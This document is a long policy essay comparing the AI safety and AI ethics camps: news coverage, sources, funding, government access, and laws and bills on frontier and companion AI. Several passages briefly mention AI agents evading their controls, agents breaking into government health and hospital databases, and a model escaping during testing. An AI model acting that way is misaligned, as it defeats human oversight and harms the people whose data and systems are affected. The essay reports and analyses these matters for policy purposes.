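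A count of articles also gives a front-page headline the same weight as a paragraph on page 20. Critics of the 2023 open letters objected mainly to the headlines, and extinction could have dominated the front pages for a few weeks even with a small share of total coverage. The warnings of autumn 2026 fall outside the period the count covers.

News outlets can cover present harms extensively without sharing the concerns of AI ethics researchers. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared American outlets by political leaning. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36 per cent of right-wing outlets' articles about AI's negative effects and in 25 per cent of left-wing outlets'. But the right-wing outlets were often writing about discrimination against conservatives, or about Google's image generator depicting America's founders as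 people of colour. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that rejected applicants of colour and on the wrongful arrest of a woman who was eight months pregnant.

The outlets also differed about what counts as an unsafe AI system. Right-wing outlets concentrated on systems that might wipe out humanity or escape its control, while left-wing outlets concentrated on chatbots with crude safeguards that users could easily get round. This is a little surprising, given that American liberals now worry more about extinction than conservatives do. But the articles date from before that gap opened, and only about 460 came from right-wing outlets, so they are a poor guide to what conservatives read in 2026.

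Opinion pages give outsiders a better chance to choose the subject. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) examined 74 opinion articles about AI published in Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. The main argument concerned a short-term risk in 31 of them, a long-term or existential risk in 11, and something other than risk in 32. Academics wrote eight of the 11 articles on long-term or existential risk, people with links to industry wrote three, and politicians and campaign groups wrote none.

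None of the computer scientists who contributed articles wrote about long-term risk either, though most of them wrote about short-term risk. One mathematician contributed to four of the 11 long-term articles, which suggests that a single professor can account for much of the debate about extinction in a small country.

### Whom journalists quote

Companies were prominent in AI news before ChatGPT. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes research on British coverage in 2018. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about a company's product, initiative or announcement, and industry supplied 33 per cent of the sources, almost twice as many as universities. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) found that businesspeople and scientists were both prominent voices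 in American, British, German and Swiss newspapers between 2020 and 2022, and that few articles approached AI as an ethical question.

Counts of press sources since ChatGPT's release differ on how far companies dominate. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found that 67 per cent of the people quoted in a sample of *New York Times* articles worked in commercial technology, while 3.5 per cent of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations. *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?* (Lüders, Promies and colleagues) found that ten German newspapers quoted businesspeople and scientists almost equally often. *¿Quién puede hablar sobre inteligencia artificial?* (Eizmendi-Iraola and Peña-Fernández, 2026) found that business sources led in two Spanish newspapers.

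| Count | Newspapers and period | Business | Academics | Government or politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute | British media, 2018 | 33% | A little over half as many | – |
| Lüders and colleagues | Ten German newspapers, November 2022 to April 2024 | 30% | 30% | 12% |
| Barakat | *New York Times*, January to March 2024 | 67% | Part of the remaining 33% | Part of the remaining 33% |
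| Eizmendi-Iraola and Peña-Fernández | *El País* and *El Mundo*, January to June 2025 | 49% | 31% | 13% |

Some of the differences come from the definitions. The Spanish "business" category includes consultants and other private-sector professionals. The German count covers only articles about text-generating AI and only people who said something about it. The American sample, however, includes a story about a lawsuit brought by the social network X, and reporters covering a lawsuit will naturally talk about the company that filed it. German reporters may also rely more on professors because most of the leading AI companies are in America.

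People who are quoted often are not always treated as authorities on what AI can do. Lüders and colleagues found that, of the German speakers who counted as experts, 41 per cent were quoted for their ability to build AI systems, 25 per cent for their ethical judgement, and only 20 per cent for their scientific knowledge of how the systems work. Many scientists commented on the consequences of AI and left its makers to explain the technology. These categories are tentative because coders did not always agree on how to classify a speaker.

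Barakat similarly noticed in New York that reporters called people from technology companies "AI experts" but described a professor at Berkeley as an "outside expert". Readers may therefore learn whether a new model is dangerous, or whether it works at all, from someone who sells it.

Elon Musk and Sam Altman together made up only about 5 per cent of the speakers in the German newspapers. Media attention used to be more concentrated, at least among scholars. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) cites a 2019 study in which the ten most-cited AI scholars took up 70 per cent of the media space over 30 years of American and British coverage.

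These counts support the view that companies are heard most in the press, though more clearly in New York than in Germany. They can't show whether journalists favour AI safety over AI ethics, because none of them records which community a speaker belongs to. An executive or a professor may warn of extinction or dismiss it. The German figures suggest that ethicists can still be heard after a warning about catastrophe. In April 2023, just after the pause letter, people offering ethical judgements became slightly more visible than ordinary users of AI, but only 24 people offered such judgements that month.

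### Workers, women and poorer countries

Company executives are prominent even in articles about job loss. *AI and the Future of Work* (De Leon, Griffin and colleagues, 2026), a student project at Columbia University, analysed 148 articles about AI and work published between August 2025 and March 2026. Technology executives were sources in 55 articles and economists or other academics in 53. In 117 articles (79 per cent), nobody whose work was affected was quoted directly.

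The sample includes publications from consultancies and think tanks, which seldom interview clerks or nurses. But newspapers and magazines were not obviously better. Only three of the 18 articles from the *New York Times* included a worker's voice, and none of the seven from *The Economist* did. Ethan Mollick likewise complained to Mills that the perspectives of workers and managers rarely came up because "it's all tech people talk".

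A reporter's choice of sources affects what readers learn. Some companies have blamed AI for ordinary redundancies, which can make them look innovative to investors, and a reporter who speaks only to the chief executive may not find this out. Workers can also describe what they have done about AI. In a survey of just over 80 workers by De Leon and colleagues, 53 per cent had challenged how AI would be used in their workplace, and 60 per cent wanted legal protection against AI-related layoffs. The survey doesn't represent workers in general, but reporters could ask other workers about the same issues. Seventy per cent of the articles proposed no solution.

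Women were 27 per cent of the sources in the Spanish newspapers in 2025. An earlier study, *Women who speak about Artificial Intelligence in the Spanish digital press (2017-2021)*, put the figure at 24 per cent. Women's share is similarly low across all news worldwide. They were 23 per cent of the experts and commentators in 2025, slightly less than in 2020, according to the Global Media Monitoring Project (GMMP).

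In Spain, Eizmendi-Iraola and Peña-Fernández found that women were 40 per cent of the sources in articles about AI and education, but only 19 per cent in articles about the technology itself. Several of the best-known critics of present harms are women, including Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell. If reporters usually consult men about what AI can do, and turn to women mainly for its effects on people, these critics will have less chance to dispute the industry's account of the technology, though no study has tested this directly.

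Less is known about the press in poorer countries, because most researchers have studied rich ones. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* found that African outlets gave more of their coverage to social and economic dangers than outlets in any other region, and less to existential ones. Priorities also differ among poorer countries. Social, economic and environmental risks appeared in 45 per cent of the South African articles that Allaham and colleagues examined, and in 29 per cent of the Indian ones. Both studies included only articles in English, so they left out most of what people in these countries read.

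### Who pays

AI safety work depends heavily on one donor, Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Work on present harms has a wider range of supporters, including the Ford and MacArthur foundations, but individual grants can be small. In August 2023, for example, Ford gave Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1.1 million for two years. Three months later, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. In October 2025, a coalition of ten foundations called Humanity AI promised more than that.

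These amounts are hard to compare with one another, and harder still to compare with what companies spend on elections:

| Who | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Roughly $50 million in 2023 | AI safety |
| Humanity AI | $500 million promised over five years from 2025 | AI's effects on democracy, education, work, culture and security |
| Leading the Future, a political fund backed by technology investors and OpenAI's president | $125 million raised in 2025 | Candidates who favour lighter regulation of AI |
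| Meta | About $65 million set aside by February 2026 | State candidates friendly to the AI industry |
| Anthropic | $20 million in February 2026 | Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards |

Humanity AI's pledge comes to $100 million a year, about twice what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2023. This doesn't show that AI ethics is better funded than AI safety, because the pledged money has yet to be granted, spending on safety has grown since 2023, and some of Humanity AI's money will go to artists or schools rather than to people who investigate biased software. Still, the pledge makes it hard to argue that donors have abandoned present harms to focus on extinction.

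The companies can spend their money on elections through Leading the Future. American law bars charitable foundations from supporting candidates and tightly limits their lobbying, so a foundation can pay for a report on wrongful arrests but not for an advertisement against a politician who ignores it. Leading the Future raised $125 million before the election year began, more than Humanity AI plans to spend on all its work in a year.

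Companies also lobby directly. Meta, whose leaders had not signed the 2023 statement, spent the most in 2024, about $24 million lobbying the US federal government on AI and many other issues. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies most associated with warnings about extinction, spent far less, about $1.8 million and $0.7 million respectively.

Companies clearly outspend both research communities on politics, but they don't all back the same side. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that opposes Leading the Future. Many people in AI safety would count that as money for their cause, while critics who regard Anthropic's warnings as a way to get favourable rules would count it as ordinary corporate money.

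### Whom governments invite

AI safety's access to governments peaked at the British summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of the summit's four discussions about risk bore on catastrophe. They covered the misuse of frontier models, unpredictable leaps in the models' abilities, and loss of control. The fourth covered effects on society, including elections, human rights and fairness.

The summit's guest list was more balanced than its agenda. The government invited the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, but also AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which study AI's effects on society. AI ethics groups had little say over the agenda, however. More than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions, complained in an open letter that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI.

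Later summits turned to other subjects. In Paris in February 2025, the themes were AI in the public interest, work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The Delhi summit a year later, the first of the series in a developing country, had "safe and trusted AI" as one of its seven themes, alongside others such as jobs, science and access to computing power.

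These agendas gave more attention to workers and poorer countries than Bletchley's had, but the shift away from AI safety helped commerce at least as much as it helped AI ethics, with its concern for present harms. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, used the Paris summit to announce €109 billion of investment in AI. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI.

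A scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, which governments agreed at Bletchley to support, has continued to bring people from different camps together. The senior advisers to the resulting *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who fear losing control of AI, and Arvind Narayanan, who considers it a normal technology. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who led work on civil rights and AI in the Biden White House, is also an adviser. None of the advisers is listed as working for a company or a trade union. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body concerned with safety, help to run the report's secretariat.

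### Advisers and the people who pay them

Much of the influence inside legislatures belongs to people the public rarely sees. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid for fellows working on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention towards the risk of extinction and away from present harms. They also noted Open Philanthropy's connections to leading AI companies. Horizon replied that it did not direct the fellows' policy work.

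The reply doesn't entirely answer the criticism. A donor who gives no instructions can still affect policy by paying for people who already share the donor's interests. But Congress is short of technical staff, and a fellow hired for an interest in catastrophic risk may spend most days explaining how a language model works. Showing that the fellows changed policy would require finding a decision that their offices would have made differently without them.

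In December 2023 *Politico* reported that companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were also helping to pay for AI fellows in the Senate through a scientific association. If outside funding is a reason to distrust advisers, it should apply to these fellows too.

Records of meetings suggest that companies have the most access overall. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Companies and trade associations attended 84 of them, civil society groups 12, and academics one. The organisation has an interest in showing corporate influence, but it counted meetings that the Commission itself had disclosed. The count leaves out meetings with less senior officials and doesn't show what anyone said.

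In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio (2025) argues that the language of existential risk has persuaded lawmakers and journalists far more than sceptical accounts have, partly because decades of science fiction prepared them for it. In the policy meetings Salvaggio attended, people who doubted that superhuman AI was coming apologised for sounding like sceptics, then discussed the future in terms chosen by people who thought such AI was inevitable.

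This is one person's experience, and the claim about journalists fits poorly with the small share of coverage given to existential risk. Salvaggio also called the technology "hopelessly stupid", a judgement that now looks wrong. But observations like these are useful even to readers who disagree with Salvaggio about AI, because a guest list doesn't show whether a sceptic at the table felt free to speak.

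### What the testing institutes examine

Britain and the United States also gave AI safety researchers official jobs. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, both countries announced AI safety institutes to test advanced models and study their risks. Paul Christiano, who fears that humans could irreversibly lose control of AI, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024.

At first, the British government said its institute would examine everything from bias and misinformation to the unlikely but extreme possibility of humanity losing control of AI completely. In February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute, and ministers said it would concentrate on serious dangers with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would also work on fraud and child sexual abuse. They said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

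That June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department told it to work on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to assess foreign AI systems, and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names, but their remits are more favourable to AI safety than the new names suggest, because much of the work on catastrophic misuse continued under the heading of security. The British institute dropped bias from its work but kept fraud and child abuse, which are also present harms. Ministers kept the dangers that police forces and intelligence agencies already recognised as their responsibility, so they were evidently not choosing between mundane and apocalyptic risks.

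### Access and effect

The three views of who has too much influence are based on different evidence. People who think AI safety is over-represented can cite the Bletchley summit, the testing institutes and the congressional fellows. Those who think AI ethics is over-represented can cite the news, which covers discrimination more than extinction, though much of that coverage quotes neither an ethics researcher nor a victim. The view that companies have more influence than both is the best supported of the three, based on the sources in American newspapers, election spending and meetings in Brussels. The evidence for it is weaker in the German press and in the scientific review that followed the summit.

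All of this evidence concerns access, which is much easier to count than effect. The Senate's private forums on AI in the autumn of 2023 show how much the two can differ. The first brought together Musk, Altman, Mark Zuckerberg, union leaders, civil rights advocates and Deborah Raji, a researcher known for exposing bias in face-recognition software. Later sessions included people who fear human extinction from AI. In May 2024 the four senators who organised the forums published a "road map" for AI policy. It mentioned most of the guests' concerns but left other committees to decide how to address them. Its most specific request was at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI innovation outside defence.

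## Whether the camps' remedies agree, and which become law

AI ethics and AI safety groups agree on more than their quarrels suggest, but some of their demands conflict, so a government that listens to both can't always give both what they want. For instance, if ethics groups wanted every model open to inspection and safety groups wanted the same models locked away, no law could satisfy both. In California, the same governor vetoed each camp's stricter bill.

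### Remedies that serve both

Both camps have reasons to support outside audits, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and liability.

Outside auditors need different skills to check a hiring tool for bias than to test whether a frontier model would help an amateur make a virus, but for both they need a legal right to examine a system that its owner may prefer to keep private. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations asked the US Senate to require independent audits of advanced AI. The 20 organisations included Consumer Reports and the child-safety group Common Sense Media, as well as the Future of Life Institute.

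It is less clear who should do the auditing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private auditors. That argument doesn't apply to hiring tools, because thousands of employers use them and no agency could test them all.

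Incident reports let a regulator see when several companies have had the same failure, whether wrongful arrests or AI agents evading their controls, but companies can report only the failures they notice.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company has noticed and kept quiet. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), an official summary of a state bill, quotes an expert report on why they need special protection. According to the report, an AI company may do something plainly risky that breaks its own policies but no law. Ordinary whistleblower rules might not protect an employee who reported it. This gap could affect someone who sees a chatbot encouraging self-harm as easily as someone who sees a failed safety test.

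Liability makes a company pay for the damage it causes. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harms would create consequences for breaching a developer's other duties. Liability also compensates victims, which matters most for present harms. It deters the worst outcomes less well, because no company can pay damages far beyond what it is worth, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue.

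### Where the remedies conflict

Open models cause one of the hardest conflicts, because restricting them may contain dangerous systems but also reduces outside scrutiny and competition. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run and alter the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, other people can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies if the model turns out to be good at designing weapons. A government could restrict only the models that fail a test for specific dangers. Most models would then stay open, but the government would still have to choose between outside scrutiny and control for those that failed.

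Licensing, which requires developers to get official approval before releasing a model, gives a government a strong tool against catastrophe, but it may also protect the biggest companies from competition. A hypothetical $5 million application fee would equal 1 per cent of the yearly revenue of a company earning $500 million and half that of one earning $10 million. Sætra and Danaher quote the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who suspected that the people behind the 2023 warnings wanted regulators who would consolidate the status quo. A legislature can exempt small companies, but a small company with a dangerous model would then have fewer duties.

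People also disagree about what should trigger a legal duty. A law based on use might apply to any AI system that helps to choose job applicants, however simple, while a law based on computing power applies to any model whose training took more than a set number of calculations, whatever people do with it. A biased hiring tool can fall far below such a threshold, but a law that covers only hiring and policing would miss a model that escaped during testing, before anyone had put it to use. Sætra and Danaher agree that rules based on the area of use can't capture every risk.

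Computing power is also only a rough guide to danger, since better methods can produce a more capable model from fewer calculations. A trigger based on capability would be more accurate, but somebody would have to test each model to find out whether the law applied. A government can pass one law about uses and another about models, so the choice of trigger is a conflict only if it insists on a single one.

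A halt to frontier development is harder to reconcile with other aims. It might slow job losses, but police forces and lenders would keep the software they already have. People who regard AI as a normal technology would also see it as giving up useful products to prevent a danger they think is remote.

A slowdown that companies arrange among themselves may also conflict with competition law, which exists partly to stop powerful companies from making deals at their customers' expense. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports on an antitrust suit claiming that the four companies coordinated to slow development, which may have harmed paying subscribers. Such an agreement may seem responsible to someone who fears extinction but look like a cartel to someone who fears corporate power. The cartel objection would be much weaker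 if governments ordered the slowdown.

### Agreeing on what to do but not on why

Sætra and Danaher mention the perhaps slim possibility of a truce between the camps, following a suggestion by Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas. The idea is based on the "incompletely theorized agreement", a concept from constitutional law in which people agree on a policy but not on their reasons for wanting it. Governments adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights this way, without agreeing on where human rights come from.

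Such an agreement makes sense when the argument about reasons is unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem can't wait. The argument about extinction is unlikely to end soon, since months of discussion barely narrowed the gap between the Forecasting Research Institute's worried and sceptical participants. People disagree about whether AI poses a shared practical problem that can't wait.

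Suppose a legislature considers limits on AI systems that secretly manipulate political opinions. One member supports the limits because manipulation could decide the next election, and another because a future dictatorship could use the same methods to stay in power for centuries. They can vote for the same clause without persuading each other.

An agreement between camps that support a measure for different reasons can break down when those reasons lead to different conclusions about a new case. If an auditor found that a model was secure against terrorists but biased against women, allies who had campaigned together for the audit might disagree about whether the company could release it. A quick deal can also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. And the parties may agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI", when a useful agreement has to specify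 who must do what.

### Two California laws

In autumn 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one law on each kind of risk. He signed SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risks from frontier models, on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). He signed SB 243 on 13 October. It deals with companion chatbots, which act as friends or romantic partners. GovBuddy's *SB 243* (2025) gives the final text, and California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025) lists the bill's supporters and opponents shortly before it passed.

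| | SB 53 | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Anyone who offers companion chatbots to people in California |
| Duties towards the public | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report before releasing each new model | Maintain a protocol against suicide and self-harm content; tell users they are talking to AI if they might think otherwise; remind known minors to take a break every three hours |
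| Duties towards the state | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if a threat is imminent; send summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | From July 2027, report each year on referrals to crisis services and on suicide protocols |
| Consequences | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Injured people can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
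| Listed supporters | Existential-risk groups, trade unions, child-safety and privacy campaigners | A technology and democracy group, a psychiatrists' association and a youth council |
| Listed opponents | Eight business groups | Four business groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation |

SB 53 comes close to being an incompletely theorized agreement in practice. The Existential Risk Observatory and the Future of Life Institute backed it, and so did California's union federation and Common Sense Media. The legislators' summary puts the law's threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A union with no interest in superintelligence could support precautions against an accident of that size.

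SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of the act. This protection is too narrow to serve both camps, because an employee who reported ordinary bias would have to rely on other laws.

Common Sense Media (2025) endorsed SB 243 when its author introduced it that February. CalMatters' *Regulate AI chatbots* reports that many child-safety groups withdrew their support after late amendments narrowed the bill's requirements and removed outside audits. Some of these groups, including Common Sense Media, backed AB 1064, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed. It would have banned companion chatbots for children unless the bots were not foreseeably capable of harming them.

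Businesses opposed SB 243, and so did the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online. It argued that a mandatory suicide protocol regulates speech based on its content and that the bill didn't make clear to companies what would count as adequate. People who take present harms seriously can also oppose one another's remedies.

The final lists of supporters for the two laws have only one organisation in common, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy. The lists of opponents share three: the state Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade groups TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. These business groups evidently saw both laws as a threat, regardless of which fear motivated each law.

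Each law is also the milder of two versions. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* calls SB 53 SB 1047's "weaker sequel". People worried about children and people worried about catastrophe each got a weaker law than they had wanted. The legislature passed both bills in the same session, which suggests that lawmakers can deal with more than one kind of AI risk, although other bills may have lost out.

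### Joint campaigns, and those who stay out

Groups often unite more easily against a policy than for one. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The ban would have threatened laws against deepfakes and SB 53, a bill then before the California legislature. Public Citizen, a consumer group, describes an opposing coalition of 40 state attorneys general, 260 state lawmakers and more than 130 advocacy groups.

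Republican senators who broke with their party objected that the ban would spread deepfakes, endanger jobs and override states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Senator Ted Cruz, who championed the ban, offered a compromise with exceptions for child safety and for a Tennessee law that protects musicians' voices. The compromise collapsed when Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, withdrew her support, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

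Senators agreed less than the 99-1 vote suggests, since even Cruz voted to remove the AI moratorium once the compromise had failed. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Democratic senator Maria Cantwell defends state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving vehicles. People who feared existential risk benefited from the result, though winning the argument did not require appealing to that risk.

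The Great American AI Act, a federal draft bill from June 2026, tested whether the alliance would hold. It provided for audits of frontier developers, which AI safety groups favoured, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In exchange, it would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. State laws on companion chatbots would have survived, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*.

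Brendan Steinhauser, head of the AI safety group Alliance for Secure AI, rejected this trade. He welcomed the draft's attention to loss of control but opposed the override, arguing that state laws did far more for child safety and consumers, ArcaMax reports. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier safety, but thought the override made it harmful on balance.

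In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute recruited a much broader group for a far more radical demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The risks listed in the introduction include economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties as well as extinction. More than 700 people had signed when the statement appeared, including Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* also names Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, among the signatories. The number of signatories later passed 71,000.

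Bannon and Rice agree on very little else, so the statement shows how far people can cooperate without sharing their reasons. But it doesn't specify who decides when scientists agree or how much public support is enough, and the signatories might disagree on both. Euronews (2025) noted that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman had not signed, although both had warned about superintelligence.

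Some critics of AI's present harms reject such alliances on principle. Sætra and Danaher report that Emily Bender has argued that people who warn of extinction are "not natural allies". She sees them as powerful latecomers who overlook years of work by AI's critics. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who link the fear of extinction to eugenics, have even less reason to ally with them. Sætra and Danaher also point out that merely discussing a risk can seem to endorse a future that a critic doesn't want.

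This is a reasonable objection to signing a statement about superintelligence, but a weaker reason to oppose a whistleblower law, which would protect an employee whatever its other supporters believed. The fight over state laws also shows that groups can defeat a bill together without endorsing each other's arguments.

### The case against the companies

In November 2026 four non-profits (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) filed a lawsuit that raises both kinds of fear. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division of breaking a California law on unfair business practices. It begins with the July break-in, alleging that OpenAI did not discover it until days later and that AI agents also got into an Australian government health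 database. It then quotes the companies' leaders on what might come next, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly".

The plaintiffs want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. According to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, they say the threat of acute harms has forced them to divert resources from other planned work. This is weak evidence for the distraction claim, because plaintiffs under this law have to show that they lost something themselves, which gives them a legal reason to describe their work this way.

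The complaint makes the companies' warnings look like a risky way to avoid regulation, since opponents can now cite those warnings in court. It also illustrates the limits of liability as a deterrent. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, Anthropic has told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If so, the threat of damages would do much more to deter a company from causing a data breach than a pandemic, which strengthens the case for acting in advance.

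### Binding duties and disclosure

In American law, present harms have so far produced more specific duties than catastrophic risks have. SB 243 specifies what a company's chatbot must do, while SB 53 requires a developer to write, publish and follow a safety plan. The state can fine a developer for breaking its plan, but the developer can write an undemanding one. Older laws against discrimination and fraud also apply when someone uses AI to break them, whereas no comparable body of law covers loss of control of an AI system.

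California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). ZwillGen (2025) describes a separate group of state proposals about particular uses of AI, such as companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions.

The European Union put both approaches into one law. Its AI Act bans some practices, including social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit decisions. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the EU hurriedly changed the draft in 2023 to cover generative models. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must now assess and reduce large-scale risks, including loss of control.

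The duties on model developers began to apply in August 2025. Most of the high-risk rules were due a year later, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The proposed delay would therefore mainly affect protections against present harms. But companies had lobbied for relief and the technical standards the rules needed were late, so the proposal doesn't show that concern about catastrophe had displaced concern about present harms.

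The US Congress has considered both kinds of risk but completed little legislation. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on online harms to children that month, some of them covering chatbots. In September 2026, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

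*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals for frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
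| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rules for release | No binding federal safety standards | Developers need approval for each advanced model | Models must meet government safety standards |
| Other powers | – | – | Limits on how fast capabilities grow; liability for unintended actions against third parties |

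These bills would address the fear of losing control of AI by imposing binding duties of a kind that no state has enacted. The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, since its limits could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. It is also the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Its liability rule could help victims of more mundane harms, such as an AI agent breaking into a hospital's records. None of the three is mainly about discrimination or lost jobs.

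Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Neither SB 53 nor SB 243 requires such audits. The deadline applies only to frontier developers, so it does little to check the software employers use to choose staff.
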